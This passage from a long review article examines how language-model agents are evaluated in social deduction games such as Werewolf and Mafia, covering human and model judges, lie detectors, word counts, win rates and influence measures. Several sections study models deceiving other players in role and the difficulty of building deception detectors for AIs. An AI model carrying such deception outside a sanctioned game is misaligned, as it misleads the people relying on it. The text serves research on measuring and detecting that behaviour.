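| sunamelli | 2.21 (1) | 2.13 (1) | 1.60 (1) | 60.3% (3) |
| yharada | 2.53 (2) | 2.40 (2) | 2.47 (2) | 44.3% (7) |
| CanisLupus | 2.73 (3) | 3.03 (5=) | 3.07 (6) | 68.1% (1) |
| kanolab-nw | 2.78 (4) | 2.80 (4) | 2.87 (3) | 62.4% (2) |
| GPTaku | 2.85 (5) | 3.31 (7) | 3.69 (7) | 46.3% (6) |
| CamelliaDragons | 3.05 (6) | 3.03 (5=) | 2.97 (4=) | 55.7% (4) |
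| Character-Lab | 3.40 (7) | 2.57 (3) | 2.97 (4=) | 34.9% (8) |
| mille | 4.26 (8) | 4.43 (8) | 4.09 (8) | 47.7% (5) |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. With *n* teams and no ties, and with *d* for the difference between a team's two places, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

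For people's ranks and the weighted win rates, the squared differences add up to 52, so the correlation is 1 − 312/504, or about 0.38. That suggests a weak link between speaking well and winning, but with only eight teams, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A rough 95% range for the true value runs from −0.4 to 0.9, so the two measures could be anywhere from moderately opposed to in near-perfect agreement.

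The correlation also depends on how the organisers weighted the wins. Kano and colleagues say the weighted rate counts the villager role twice. The published figures instead match weights of six for villagers, three for werewolves and one each for the seer and the possessed, which is the mix of roles in the 13-player game. Counting villagers twice raises the correlation to about 0.60, and so does dividing wins by games. The change comes from three teams in the middle of the table. GPTaku won 36 of its 77 games, yharada 34 of 74 and mille 34 of 77, so a small change in weighting can reorder them.

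The contrast between yharada and CanisLupus does not depend on the weighting. The annotators ranked yharada second and CanisLupus third, but yharada came sixth or seventh in wins and CanisLupus came first. CanisLupus won 49 of 73 games, a win rate 21 percentage points higher than yharada's. Two equally strong teams would rarely differ this much by chance, although the gap is less surprising given that this pair was picked from 28 possible pairs. The teams differed most as werewolves, where CanisLupus won 12 of 16 games and yharada won 4 of 14.

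The rankings on separate criteria suggest a reason. People ranked yharada first for naturalness but seventh for matching its actions to its words, while CanisLupus ranked fourth for naturalness and second for matching actions to words. Across all eight teams, the rank correlation with the weighted win rate is about 0.05 for naturalness and 0.71 for matching actions to words. With simple win rates, the correlations are 0.34 and 0.83. Agents whose actions matched their words therefore tended to win more often, while naturalness was at most weakly related to winning.

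The model rankings give some support for this. GPT-5 judged all 120 five-player games and ranked the eight teams on words and actions in the same order as the four annotators did from ten games. But GPT-5's input named the winning side, and the annotators, who worked from game logs, probably knew it too. Anyone who knows that a team won may find its votes more sensible. The high marks for sUper IL's random votes are another reason for caution about this criterion.

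*Intent-driven AIWolf Agents with Hierarchical BDI Model and Personality* (Harada and Kano, 2025) reports an experiment relevant to yharada's mixed results. Harada and Kano, who built yharada, gave some agents detailed personalities that affected whom they trusted and how they behaved, then played them against plainer agents. The version of yharada in the contest differed from this design. GPT-5 gave the agents with personalities a better average rank, 2.77 against 3.23, but they won 16 of 30 times and the plainer agents 17 of 30. Harada and Kano call this a clear trade-off between resembling a human and playing well. A difference of one win is too small to show that personality made the agents weaker players, but the result does show that a change can improve a judge's rankings without noticeably increasing wins.

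### Do the model judges agree with people?

Kano and colleagues say that human and model evaluations "correlate well", with occasional changes in the rankings, but they give no coefficient. In the five-player track, the correlation between human and model rankings of the teams on the same ten games is 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.73 for GPT-5. Both models' rankings had the same top two teams and the same worst team as the human ranking. Both also placed yharada, a team from the annotators' own laboratory, second, which is some reassurance that the annotators did not favour it.

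People and GPT-4o both ranked mille last, which was an easy judgment because mille used no language model and assembled its speeches from fixed rules. Without mille, the correlations fall to about 0.53 and 0.60. People and GPT-4o disagreed most about Character-Lab, which people ranked seventh and GPT-4o ranked third. It also won the fewest games. GPT-4o's overall ranking was almost uncorrelated with the weighted win rates (−0.08).

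The 13-player track gives a better test, since every agent appeared in all ten judged games and several had copies. Each table cell lists an agent's copies in the same order. The ranks are averages over six criteria and run from 1 to 13.

| Agent | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Wins in 13 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunamelli (3 copies) | 4.60, 4.39, 4.53 | 7.20, 6.95, 6.37 | 4.03, 3.28, 4.88 | 4, 8, 8 |
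| CanisLupus (2) | 4.99, 5.56 | 5.93, 6.98 | 4.40, 5.93 | 6, 6 |
| kanolab-nw (3) | 5.76, 6.56, 6.19 | 5.73, 5.98, 5.73 | 5.95, 6.98, 6.68 | 6, 8, 6 |
| Character-Lab (2) | 7.70, 6.96 | 6.57, 5.47 | 8.03, 7.52 | 2, 4 |
| mille (2) | 10.47, 10.50 | 8.73, 8.33 | 10.92, 10.60 | 2, 6 |
| CamelliaDragons (1) | 12.30 | 11.02 | 11.78 | 6 |

The copies of each agent provide a check on the rankings' reliability, though the organisers do not seem to have planned it. People ranked two copies of kanolab-nw 0.8 places apart on average, and almost two places apart for team play (5.20 and 7.18). Part of the difference may be real, because copies had different characters and roles from game to game, but a gap of that size between two different agents is weak evidence that one is better. Still, the copies of each agent always finished next to one another. The three copies of sunamelli took the top three places,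 and the two of CanisLupus took the next two. Careless raters would not have produced that pattern, so the averages must reflect something stable about the agents.

Wins were much less stable. The two copies of mille had nearly identical ranks, but one won 2 of 13 games and the other won 6. People and both models ranked CamelliaDragons last, yet it won as many games as either copy of CanisLupus. Kano and colleagues warn that they ran too few games for dependable win rates and that a team's results also depend on its partners and opponents. The warning is justified for the 13-player track, where, for example, one copy never played the seer and the others played it only once or twice.

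GPT-5 reproduced the human order almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.32. Like people, it ranked mille and CamelliaDragons lowest, but among the other ten players its correlation with the human order was about −0.48. It ranked the three copies of sunamelli sixth, eighth and tenth, and put first a copy of Character-Lab that people had ranked ninth. GPT-4o had ranked sunamelli first in the five-player track, so a general bias against that agent's style doesn't explain the lower rankings. It may have confused who said what in the longer logs, but nobody has tested that explanation.

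The organisers' statement is therefore right about GPT-5 and wrong about GPT-4o in the larger game. Even GPT-5 may be weaker on some criteria. Harada and Kano compared its rankings with people's and found high correlations for every five-player criterion except consistency, for which they checked the speeches themselves. In the 13-player track, GPT-5 gave CamelliaDragons a middling average rank of 7.6 for consistency, while people gave it 11.8. A researcher who wants to replace people with a model has to check that particular model for each criterion and size of game.

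### The missing criterion

GPT-5's agreement with people shows that a model can apply the contest's criteria much as people do. But those criteria don't cover influence, which the developers of kanolab-nw measured themselves. As the seer, the possessed or a werewolf, their agent could end the day with a speech that cast suspicion on a chosen target. As the possessed in the five-player track, it tried this on the first day of 15 games, and the other players voted out the target in 11 of them. As a werewolf in the 13-player track, it succeeded in only 2 of 27 attempts.

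Neither figure isolates the effect of the final speech. Watanabe and Kano found that in the successful five-player games, the agent had usually claimed to be the seer early in the day and reported the target as a werewolf, as Ben did to Ana, so the others were already suspicious. In one of the two 13-player successes, the three werewolves voted together and no villager joined them. The failed speeches usually hinted at suspicion without asking anyone to vote. Still, success fell from 73% to 7% while the human rankings barely changed, with kanolab-nw fourth of eight in the smaller game and its copies sixth to eighth of 13 in the larger one.

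Influence and good judgement also do not always go together. Mikami and Yamato (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Protocols and Natural Language for Tactical Communication*, examined logs of games between Werewolf agents. They found that some agents identified roles accurately but could not sway the others, while some steered the vote despite being wrong about who the werewolves were. A criterion for persuasion would give the second kind of agent a high score, so it would need to record which side the vote helped.

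AIWolfDial announced a nine-player game for its 2026 contest, and a track in which agents may speak at any moment. It also said it might select the top teams using both subjective evaluation and win rates. If it had done so in the 2025 five-player track, sunamelli and CanisLupus would have made the top three on both measures. The organisers would have had to choose a third team from yharada, which people ranked higher, and kanolab-nw, which won more often.

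## Model judges, lie detectors and word counts

Researchers who run thousands of games cannot have people read them all, so many of them use software. Model judges score the players, detectors predict who is lying or who the werewolves are, and word counts show whether werewolves use different vocabulary from other players. All three methods are fast and cheap, but the meaning of their numbers depends on what the program could see and what the researchers counted as a right answer.

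### A judge that has read the ending

AIWolfDial's model judges had access to the result of each game, as did the judge in a much larger comparison, *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026). Ten models played 22 games against one another, including Werewolf. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, used the full transcripts of all 4,588 matches to score every player on seven dimensions: believability, relationships, knowledge, keeping secrets, following social rules, financial benefit and achieving the goal. A player's overall score was the average of the seven.

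In 18 of the games, the players compete and the rules give each player a reward at the end. The researchers took every pair of players who finished the same match with different rewards. A pair counted as 1 if the judge gave the higher score to the player with the higher reward, 0.5 if the judge scored them equally, and 0 otherwise. The average over 15,501 pairs was 92.5%.

The transcripts included the outcome, so this agreement is not strong evidence that the judge can recognise good play. One of the seven dimensions is whether the player achieved their goal, which in a competitive game is usually to win. A judge could ignore every speech, give all players the same marks on the other six dimensions, and reach 100% agreement by giving the winner a higher mark for the goal.

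Without the goal score, agreement fell by 11.5 points to 81.0%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. Hindsight may also have affected the other six scores, as it may have in AIWolfDial, but the drop does not measure any such effect.

Much of the agreement may have nothing to do with speech. In six of the 18 competitive games, including Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players do not communicate. He and colleagues pool the pairs from every game and do not report agreement for Werewolf separately. In Werewolf and the other team games, one model plays every member of a team, so each pair compares two models. A more capable model may win more often and write better speeches without winning because of the speeches.

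The same problem affects the comparison of whole models. The models' average judge scores had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their ratings from game results, or 0.95 without the goal score. But the models ranged from a 1.7-billion-parameter model to GPT-5-mini, and many measures of general ability would put them in a similar order. Their game ratings also had a correlation of 0.79 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning that involves no conversation.

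The researchers conclude that game results make a judge unnecessary for scoring performance. They do not use the agreement to argue that a model can grade speeches. To test whether the judge can assess speech, they could withhold the result, end each transcript before the final vote and have the judge rescore the players. If the scores changed a great deal, the original scores depended heavily on hindsight.

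As with human raters, adding more model judges does not remove a preference they all share. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) used three model judges on two kinds of open-ended task. Agreement between judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.47 on one and 0.58 on the other, although their scores were consistently highly correlated. This can happen when two judges rank answers in the same order but one gives lower marks throughout. The judges' average score also correlated strongly with human scores, which supports using it in place of human raters, although any weaknesses in the human ratings would carry over.

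Model judges might share biases, such as a preference for machine-written text. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), strong model judges gave debate speeches by GPT-4.1 higher marks than speeches by expert human debaters. Agreement among the judges doesn't show whether the model's speeches were better or the judges favored a style close to their own.

### Finding the mafia in a transcript

A detector has a more definite task than a judge, because its guess about who is mafia is either right or wrong. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) used a detector to compare GPT-4o, now an old model, with people. They ran 35 games of Mafia, each with ten copies of GPT-4o, two of them mafia. They took 28 human games from an existing collection, whose players came from Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. The detector, GPT-4-Turbo, read the transcripts with the roles removed and guessed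 which two players were mafia.

The detector found at least one mafia member in 52.27% of cases for the models and 58.62% for the people. It found both members in 8.09% of cases for the models and 12.64% for the people. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models were harder to catch and therefore better at deception.

Each game supplies one case per day, because the researchers gave the detector the transcript up to the end of the first day, then up to the end of the second, and so on. The table shows how often the detector found at least one mafia member. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the success rate of someone who names two players at random in a ten-player game after ruling out anyone killed at night, since the mafia kill only bystanders.

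| Transcript up to | Model games | Human games | Guessing among ten players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 38% |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) | 42% |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) | 46% |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 52% |
| All transcripts | 58 of 111 (52%) | 51 of 87 (59%) | |

The overall difference is about 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −8 to +20 points even if all 198 transcripts were independent. Transcripts from the same games overlap, so the true uncertainty is larger. Kao and colleagues describe the result as consistent across days, but on the fourth day the detector did better on the model games. That reversal comes from only 17 games and may be due to chance, as may the overall difference.

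Part of the gap also comes from the number of players. The human games had 9.46 players on average, so a random guess was slightly more likely to succeed in them. The researchers calculated that guessing would find at least one mafia member in 37.77% of model games and 40.29% of human games. The detector beat those rates by 14.5 and 18.3 points, which leaves a gap of less than 4 points.

The two sets of transcripts also differ greatly in length. The average message was 110 words long in the model games and 6 in the human games, and the models sent almost four times as many messages. Multiplying average message length by the average number of messages gives roughly 29,500 words per model game and 430 per human game. The detector may have missed clues in the longer transcripts, or human habits may have been easier for it to recognise.

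Kao and colleagues reject the first possibility because the detector's accuracy rose as it read more days. But each new day adds votes and a night killing as well as talk. The killings alone make guessing easier, as the last column of the table shows, and the detector's written explanations often cite votes and killings. Its accuracy could therefore rise with each day even if the extra talk made its task harder. A better test would have the models write messages of about six words, or match the transcripts for length in some other way, and then run several detectors.

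Even a large difference would not necessarily reflect the mafia's skill. A detector has to tell mafia from bystanders, so it will also fail if the bystanders sound guilty. In one model game it accused Ronny, a bystander, partly because he suggested that other players were steering the conversation. Ronny may simply have sounded suspicious, though the researchers take the mistake as evidence that the mafia had blended in. If every copy of GPT-4o talks like a cautious suspect, the mafia can be hard to find even when they aren't especially good at deceiving others.

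### When a wolf is not lying

To connect detection to deception, the researchers count everything a mafia player says as a lie, because the mafia is a deceptive role. By that rule, Ben, a mafia player, lies when he asks Eva whom she suspects.

Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, use a more careful definition. They label a statement by comparing it with what the speaker privately knew at the time. If *K* is that knowledge, a statement is true if *K* implies it, false if *K* implies its opposite, and neutral otherwise. Guesses, opinions and questions are usually neutral. Applied to the five-player game with Ben as the only werewolf, the two definitions give very different labels:

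| Speaker | Statement | Label from the speaker's knowledge | Label from the speaker's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, werewolf | "I am the seer." | False | Lie |
| Ben, werewolf | "Ana is the werewolf." | False | Lie |
| Omar, villager | "Ana is the werewolf." | Neutral | Not a lie |
| Ben, werewolf | "Ana claimed to be the seer." | True | Lie |
| Ben, werewolf | "Whom does everyone suspect?" | Neutral | Lie |

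Omar is wrong about Ana, but he doesn't know her role, so he isn't lying. Ben says the same words and is lying, because he knows he is the only werewolf.

Kang and colleagues produced labels of this kind for 2,360 utterances from recorded human games of One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a version with a single night in which some roles can swap players' cards. They noted by hand what each player had done that night, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro use the complete game record to label the statements. People agreed with 96.6% of its labels on a sample of the games between novices.

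Most of the utterances were neutral, so a model can have high overall accuracy even if it is poor at detecting lies. The researchers gave 12 models the conversation, with images and sound, but not the hidden roles. On the novice games, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the highest overall accuracy, 76.4%, yet it correctly identified essentially none of the false statements. GPT-4o scored 74.0% overall but only 27.6% on statements that were either true or false. All 12 models are old by the standards of December 2026. Newer ones may do much better, but high overall accuracy could still hide poor lie detection.

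Truth labels still miss some deception. If Ben tries to distract the others from himself by truthfully pointing out that Eva has been quiet, he is misleading them without lying. To detect this, a scorer needs evidence of what Ben was trying to do as well as what he knew.

### Asking the speakers whether they lied

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) tried to determine each speaker's purpose by asking the speaker. Their game has four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor, all played by language models. After each statement, the speaker privately reports whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether by omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players say whether they think it was deceptive and how suspicious they are.

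This gives every statement its own label, which neither a game result nor a player's role can do. But the researchers then treat the speaker's report as the correct answer when they calculate how well the other players detect deception. They do not check the reports against the roles or events of the game. The reports look odd:

| Role | Statements | Reported as deceptive by the speaker | Share |
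|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 107 | 71% |
| Werewolf | 74 | 56 | 76% |
| Seer | 61 | 45 | 74% |
| Doctor | 39 | 27 | 69% |

Villagers called their own statements deceptive almost as often as werewolves did, even though villagers have no secret ability to conceal and good reason to be open. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to villagers admitting to hedging and cautious omissions. If so, the label covers both "I'm not sure about Ben yet" and a false claim to be the seer. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are subjective and that asking for them may change how the agents play.

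Because the speakers called most of their statements deceptive, the detection results are weaker than they seem. In the paper's summary, the other players have a precision of 71–73%, meaning that the speaker agreed with 71–73% of their judgements that a statement was deceptive. But by the paper's counts, about 72% of all the judgements were of statements the speaker had reported as deceptive, so a player who called everything deceptive would have had about the same precision and caught every case. The other players' accuracy was only 52%. Their suspicion scores barely separated statements reported as deceptive from the rest, at 0.55 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

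Several of the paper's figures also conflict. In the summary, there are 7,320 statements and werewolves deceived in 31% of turns, while in the table by role, there are 324 statements and the rate for werewolves is 76%. According to the text, omissions often escape notice and fabrications attract attention, but in the paper's own table, the other players flagged 57.5% of omissions and 40.1% of fabrications. These conflicts make the paper more useful for its method than for its estimates of how often models lie or catch each other.

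A separate model, rather than the speaker, could label the statements. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us, in which impostors hide among a crew, and used Gemini to classify deceptive utterances. Gemini labeled 91.2% of them as equivocation (vague and noncommittal language) and only 2.2% as falsification. In a check of 50 utterances, Gemini agreed with people 86% of the time, but two raters choosing categories at random in those proportions would agree about 84% of the time. The two human coders agreed on only 73%, so the sample may have been more mixed than the full set. Readers cannot calculate kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, without the label counts for the sample. Vagueness is also weak evidence of deception, because an honest crew member who saw very little would be vague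 too.

Role-play also makes deception detectors harder to test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They consider it unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is doing this or only following instructions in a fictional setting.

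They suggest changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it. In Werewolf, a researcher could make the other players openly sceptical of late seer claims. If the agent playing Ben then chose a different lie, that would suggest it was considering their beliefs. If it made the same claim, it might only be repeating what werewolves usually say. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use a detector trained on Werewolf to catch deception elsewhere, but less for scoring the game, since a lie can help Ben's side either way.

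### Counting the words of wolves

Cui and colleagues used word counts, human raters and model judges to study what they describe as the language that goes with a role. They don't claim to detect lies. Their Chinese games produced 5,404 usable public speeches by 12 models. Each game pitted three ordinary wolves and a wolf king, which can shoot another player as it dies, against four ordinary villagers, a seer, a witch, a hunter and a guard.

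The researchers showed how special roles can spoil a comparison by training simple text classifiers on short sequences of characters. One classifier separated the wolf side, including the wolf king, from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy. Another separated the good side's special roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, although all of those players want the same side to win. A classifier can therefore score well by learning how a seer or a guard talks, without detecting deception. Both figures may also be too high, because speeches from the same game could appear in both the training and test data.

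That is why the main comparison covered only ordinary wolves and villagers, excluding even the wolf king, who often imitates a special role. This reduced the problem but did not remove it. Ordinary wolves who falsely claimed to be the seer remained in the data, because the researchers filtered speeches by the speaker's real role, not by what the speaker said. Wolves also still knew their teammates and had a different goal from villagers.

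For the word counts, the researchers compiled lists for 12 categories, such as certainty, aggression and emotional intensification. A speech's score was roughly the number of matches per 100 words. They then estimated the difference between wolves and villagers with

score = baseline for the model + β × wolf + λ × length

where *wolf* is 1 for a wolf and 0 for a villager. The number of interest is β, the difference that remains after allowing for each model's usual style and the length of the speech.

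Wolves used more words of both certainty (β = 0.074) and uncertainty (0.072), and fewer aggressive words (−0.122). They also scored higher on emotional intensification (0.139), which might suggest that lying made the models sound agitated.

That result depended on one word, *tai* ("too"). The list for emotional intensification had 13 entries, and the researchers removed each in turn. Without *tai*, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002. Removing any other entry left it between 0.134 and 0.146. *Tai* often had little to do with emotion. One wolf used it to say that two matching inspection reports were "too much of a coincidence", and a villager used it to call a vote too absurd. In another speech it was part of a phrase meaning "does not really support".

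The human ratings confirm that the word count was a poor measure of emotion. The three annotators rated how emotional each speech was from 0 to 3, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.157 with the count of *tai*. They did rate wolves' speeches as slightly more emotional, by 0.19 points, so there may be a real difference in emotional tone.

A word count is much safer when saying the word is itself the behavior being measured. In Chameleon, one of the games that He and colleagues used, every player except the Chameleon knows a secret word and must show that they know it without giving it away. The researchers counted the games in which a player who knew the word made the mistake of saying it during the discussion. When they checked 40 of these games by hand, the player had stated or confirmed the word in 36 and had named it only as one possibility in the other four. Naming the word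 plausibly hurts the other players, because a caught Chameleon can still guess it. The Chameleon guessed correctly in 63% of games after someone had named the word and in 15% when nobody had.

### Close agreement about unverified speeches

Cui and colleagues also asked five model judges to decide whether single speeches came from wolves or villagers. Each judge saw two example speeches of each kind by the same model, taken from other games, and then classified 480 speeches, half of them by wolves. Accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 70.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The least accurate judge, gpt-oss-120b, recognised about 80% of the villagers but only 41% of the wolves, because it tended to classify speeches as villagers'. People judging lies have a similar bias towards believing what they hear.

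These results show that a wolf's speech often differs recognisably from a villager's, even without the rest of the game, but not that the judges recognised lies. The correct label depends on the speaker's role, so a judge that labels a wolf "villager" is wrong even if the wolf made only true statements.

Another experiment tested whether the wolf role itself changes the wording. Six models wrote speeches for the same 200 points in the games, once as an ordinary villager speaking normally, once as a wolf speaking as a villager would, and once as a wolf trying to avoid suspicion. The certainty score was 0.164 higher in the first wolf version than in the villager version, and 0.178 higher in the second. The public conversation was the same each time, so the instructions must have caused the change. But the instructions changed both the role and the speaker's aim, so the experiment cannot separate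 their effects. The researchers also did not check whether the speeches were true.

The human raters found clearer differences than the word counts did. On a scale from 0 to 3, wolves scored 0.42 points higher for explaining themselves excessively, 0.32 for presenting themselves as trustworthy and 0.26 for talking about themselves. The raters found no clear difference in unsupported certainty, although wolves used more words of certainty. The two measures can disagree because raters consider whether a confident claim has any basis, which a word count doesn't measure.

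The three raters agreed closely with one another. A model also rated speeches using the same scoring guide, and its scores correlated with the raters' at 0.67 to 0.92. People and models can therefore apply the guide consistently.

Yet all of them could agree that Ben explains himself too much without knowing whether anything he said was false. They saw single speeches without the roles or the rest of the game, and nobody had established which statements were true. A villager may over-explain when accused, and a wolf who stays calm may lie in one short sentence. Cui and colleagues have released their game logs, so researchers could now label each statement by what its speaker knew, as Kang and colleagues did, and test whether wolves over-explain more when they lie than when they tell the truth.

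## Game results and effects on other players

Checking whether a werewolf's statement was true does not show whether it helped the werewolf. Game results give some evidence of this, and raters cannot disagree about who won. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) rank language models by results in *Game Arena* for this reason. They argue that human and model judges apply inconsistent standards and favour long or flattering answers. But a result reflects the whole game, so other researchers have looked for more immediate effects of speech by comparing what listeners believed or did before and after it.

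### What a win rate mixes together

An agent's win rate depends heavily on the rules. To find fair rules for an eight-player game, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor who can protect one player each night, and four villagers. They ran 500 games under each of four sets of rules. Under the standard set, the villagers' side won 73.4% of games, partly because the seer announced their role at once and the doctor protected them every night. The villagers' side won 56.7% after the researchers stopped doctors from protecting themselves or protecting the same player two nights in a row, let tied votes eliminate nobody, and rotated the order of speaking and voting.

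Six of the eight players are on the villagers' side, which won 73.4% of games under the standard rules. A player with a random role would therefore have won about 62% of games under those rules (0.75 × 73.4 + 0.25 × 26.6) and about 53% under the new ones. The model was equally skilled under both, so a win rate above 50% does not by itself show skill. The rules also affect the value of a speech, because speaking up early is riskier for a seer when the doctor cannot protect the same player every night.

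Survival is an even poorer measure, because it penalises a player whose death helps their team win. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had recent models play Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf in which an evil team protects its leader, the Demon. In one game, copies of GPT-6 Astra made up the evil team. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. A teammate then suggested that the Demon accuse him of being evil. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them used a special power to confirm that he had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

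Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also calculated several such measures and found them uninformative. The survival rate of important roles was about 0.5 for most models. Precision in identifying opponents was about 0.65 for all models, and a score for successful voting was close to 1. The researchers attribute this to capable models settling on a shared target during the discussion to avoid standing out, so that a vote mostly reflects conformity.

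An Elo rating, which comes from chess, takes the strength of opponents into account. If player A's rating is *d* points above player B's, A's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

GPT-6 Astra came first in Patel's 386 games, with a rating about 430 points above that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released seven months earlier. Under the rating formula, that gap means GPT-6 Astra should win about 92% of games between the two.

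Elo does not separate a player's skill from the effects of their teammates and role. In Patel's games, one model filled every seat on a team, so no model was paired with a weaker one. Foaster, which ran a Werewolf benchmark with models from 2025, used a similar design and gave each model separate ratings as werewolves and as villagers. But these ratings measure teams made up of copies of one model. A werewolf team can also win by choosing its night victims well or because the villagers make mistakes, so a high rating does not show that its speeches were persuasive.

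A win rate does not distinguish a player's blunder from a clever recovery in the same game. In one of Foaster's games, a werewolf called Hugo, played by Kimi-K2, let slip that the werewolves had attacked Alice during the night, which only a werewolf or the witch could know. When Alice challenged him, he claimed to be the witch and said he had saved her. Many players accepted the story until the real witch used a potion to kill.

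### How many games it takes

Luck is the easiest of these problems to quantify. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether two agents differ in their true win rates. With the usual 5% threshold and 80% chance of detection, the number of games that each agent must play is approximately

*n* = 2 × 7.85 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average of the two win rates, *d* is the difference between them, and 7.85 reflects the two conventions. For win rates of 55% and 50%, *p* is 0.525 and *d* is 0.05, so each agent needs about 1,570 games. Comparing one agent with a fixed 50% takes about half as many.

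Few contests come close to playing enough games to detect small differences between models. Foaster's first ranking had seven models and ten matches for each pair, so each model played 60 matches. With that many, two models' win rates would have to differ by about 26 percentage points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Studying one role takes far more games. An agent with a random seat in an eight-player game is the seer one time in eight, so detecting a five-point difference between two agents as seers would take about 12,500 games each. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a scheduler that can save some of this effort by assigning more matches to pairs of models whose order is still uncertain. Across ten different games, some of them social, it saved roughly 62% of the matches.

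### Game Arena's 31,472 games

*Game Arena*, published in September 2026, is large enough to avoid most of these problems. Eight models played 31,472 games of Werewolf, so each model filled about 31,000 seats on average, including about 3,900 as the seer.

The researchers wanted a rating that separates skill from the luck of the role. They calculated each model's win rate in each role, then imagined a contest with three participants. Two participants each pick a model, aiming for a higher win rate than the other in the role the third picks. The third picks a role to make the gap between the two models as large as possible. The researchers solved for an equilibrium, a mix of choices in which none of the three could gain by changing their own, and chose the one that spread the choices most widely. A model's rating is its average advantage against the opponents and roles in that mix. Roles in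 which all the models do about equally well therefore count for less.

| Model | Role-adjusted rating | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | 0 |

Both ratings ranked the models in the same order. With random roles and this many games, differences in role assignment had probably balanced out already. The adjustment would matter more in a small contest. The new method gave narrower margins of error, but some gaps were still tiny. The two Elo points between Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 correspond to an expected win rate of 50.3%, and distinguishing that from 50% would take more than 200,000 games.

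These models are no longer current. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* shows a Werewolf leaderboard from January 22, 2026, with the same two models on top. Patel's results cover newer models, but in a different game.

Rating models separately in each role ties game results somewhat more closely to what the models say. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did poorly as the seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had trouble sharing private information without attracting suspicion. That is plausible, but a seer can also fail by inspecting the wrong players.

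The researchers also estimated how a team's win rate would change if one model replaced another in a given role. Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview raised the estimated win rate in every role. The researchers then tried to rank the 28 possible pairs of models as partners, but the results were inconclusive because, even with 31,472 games, nearly half of the possible comparisons between pairs had no data.

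### From the sheriff's summary to every message

In 2024, Du and Zhang made an early attempt to measure influence directly. They measured what they called opinion leadership by relative trust in the sheriff and by how players switched to the sheriff's vote after the closing summary, both described earlier. Vote switches reflect the effect of a speech much more closely than a win rate does.

Some of the measured influence may come from the role itself, because the sheriff sets the speaking order and speaks last. A player who already agrees with the sheriff cannot switch, so a sheriff who sides with the majority has little chance to score. Some players might also have changed their minds without the sheriff's summary.

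Karpov and colleagues extended the idea to every public message. In *MafiaScope*, each living agent privately ranks the others by suspicion after each message. If *q*(*j*) is the share of agents whose top suspect is player *j*, the shift in collective suspicion is

*D* = ½ Σ |*q*(*j*) after − *q*(*j*) before|

In the game where Gray later cast the misplaced vote, Logan, a Mafia member, criticised Gray's reading of the first night. Before the message, three of the six living players suspected Alex most, two suspected Gray and one suspected Casey. Afterwards, four suspected Gray and two suspected Logan, so *D* was 4/6. Logan had drawn suspicion towards Gray but also towards himself, and both shifts count towards *D*. The players eventually voted Gray out.

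The private questions did not noticeably disturb play. The Mafia won 84 of 120 games with the questions and 89 of 120 without them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The answers can be unstable, though. When the researchers asked the same question five times at each of nine saved points, the agents' top suspects disagreed in 42 of 90 pairs of answers. All the disagreements came from introductions and nights, when agents had little to go on or were not in open discussion. At the three points from discussion or voting, every answer matched, but three points are too few to show that answers are stable whenever players talk.

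### Votes before and after one message

Zhang and colleagues, whose unstable training on wins the first section described, used a before-and-after measure to train models. Their task comes from Avalon, in which players vote on whether to approve a team for each mission. The trained agent sees a proposed team and aims for either approval or rejection. The other agents vote once without hearing from it. It then gives one public response, and they vote again. The shift is

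share voting as intended after the response − share voting as intended before it

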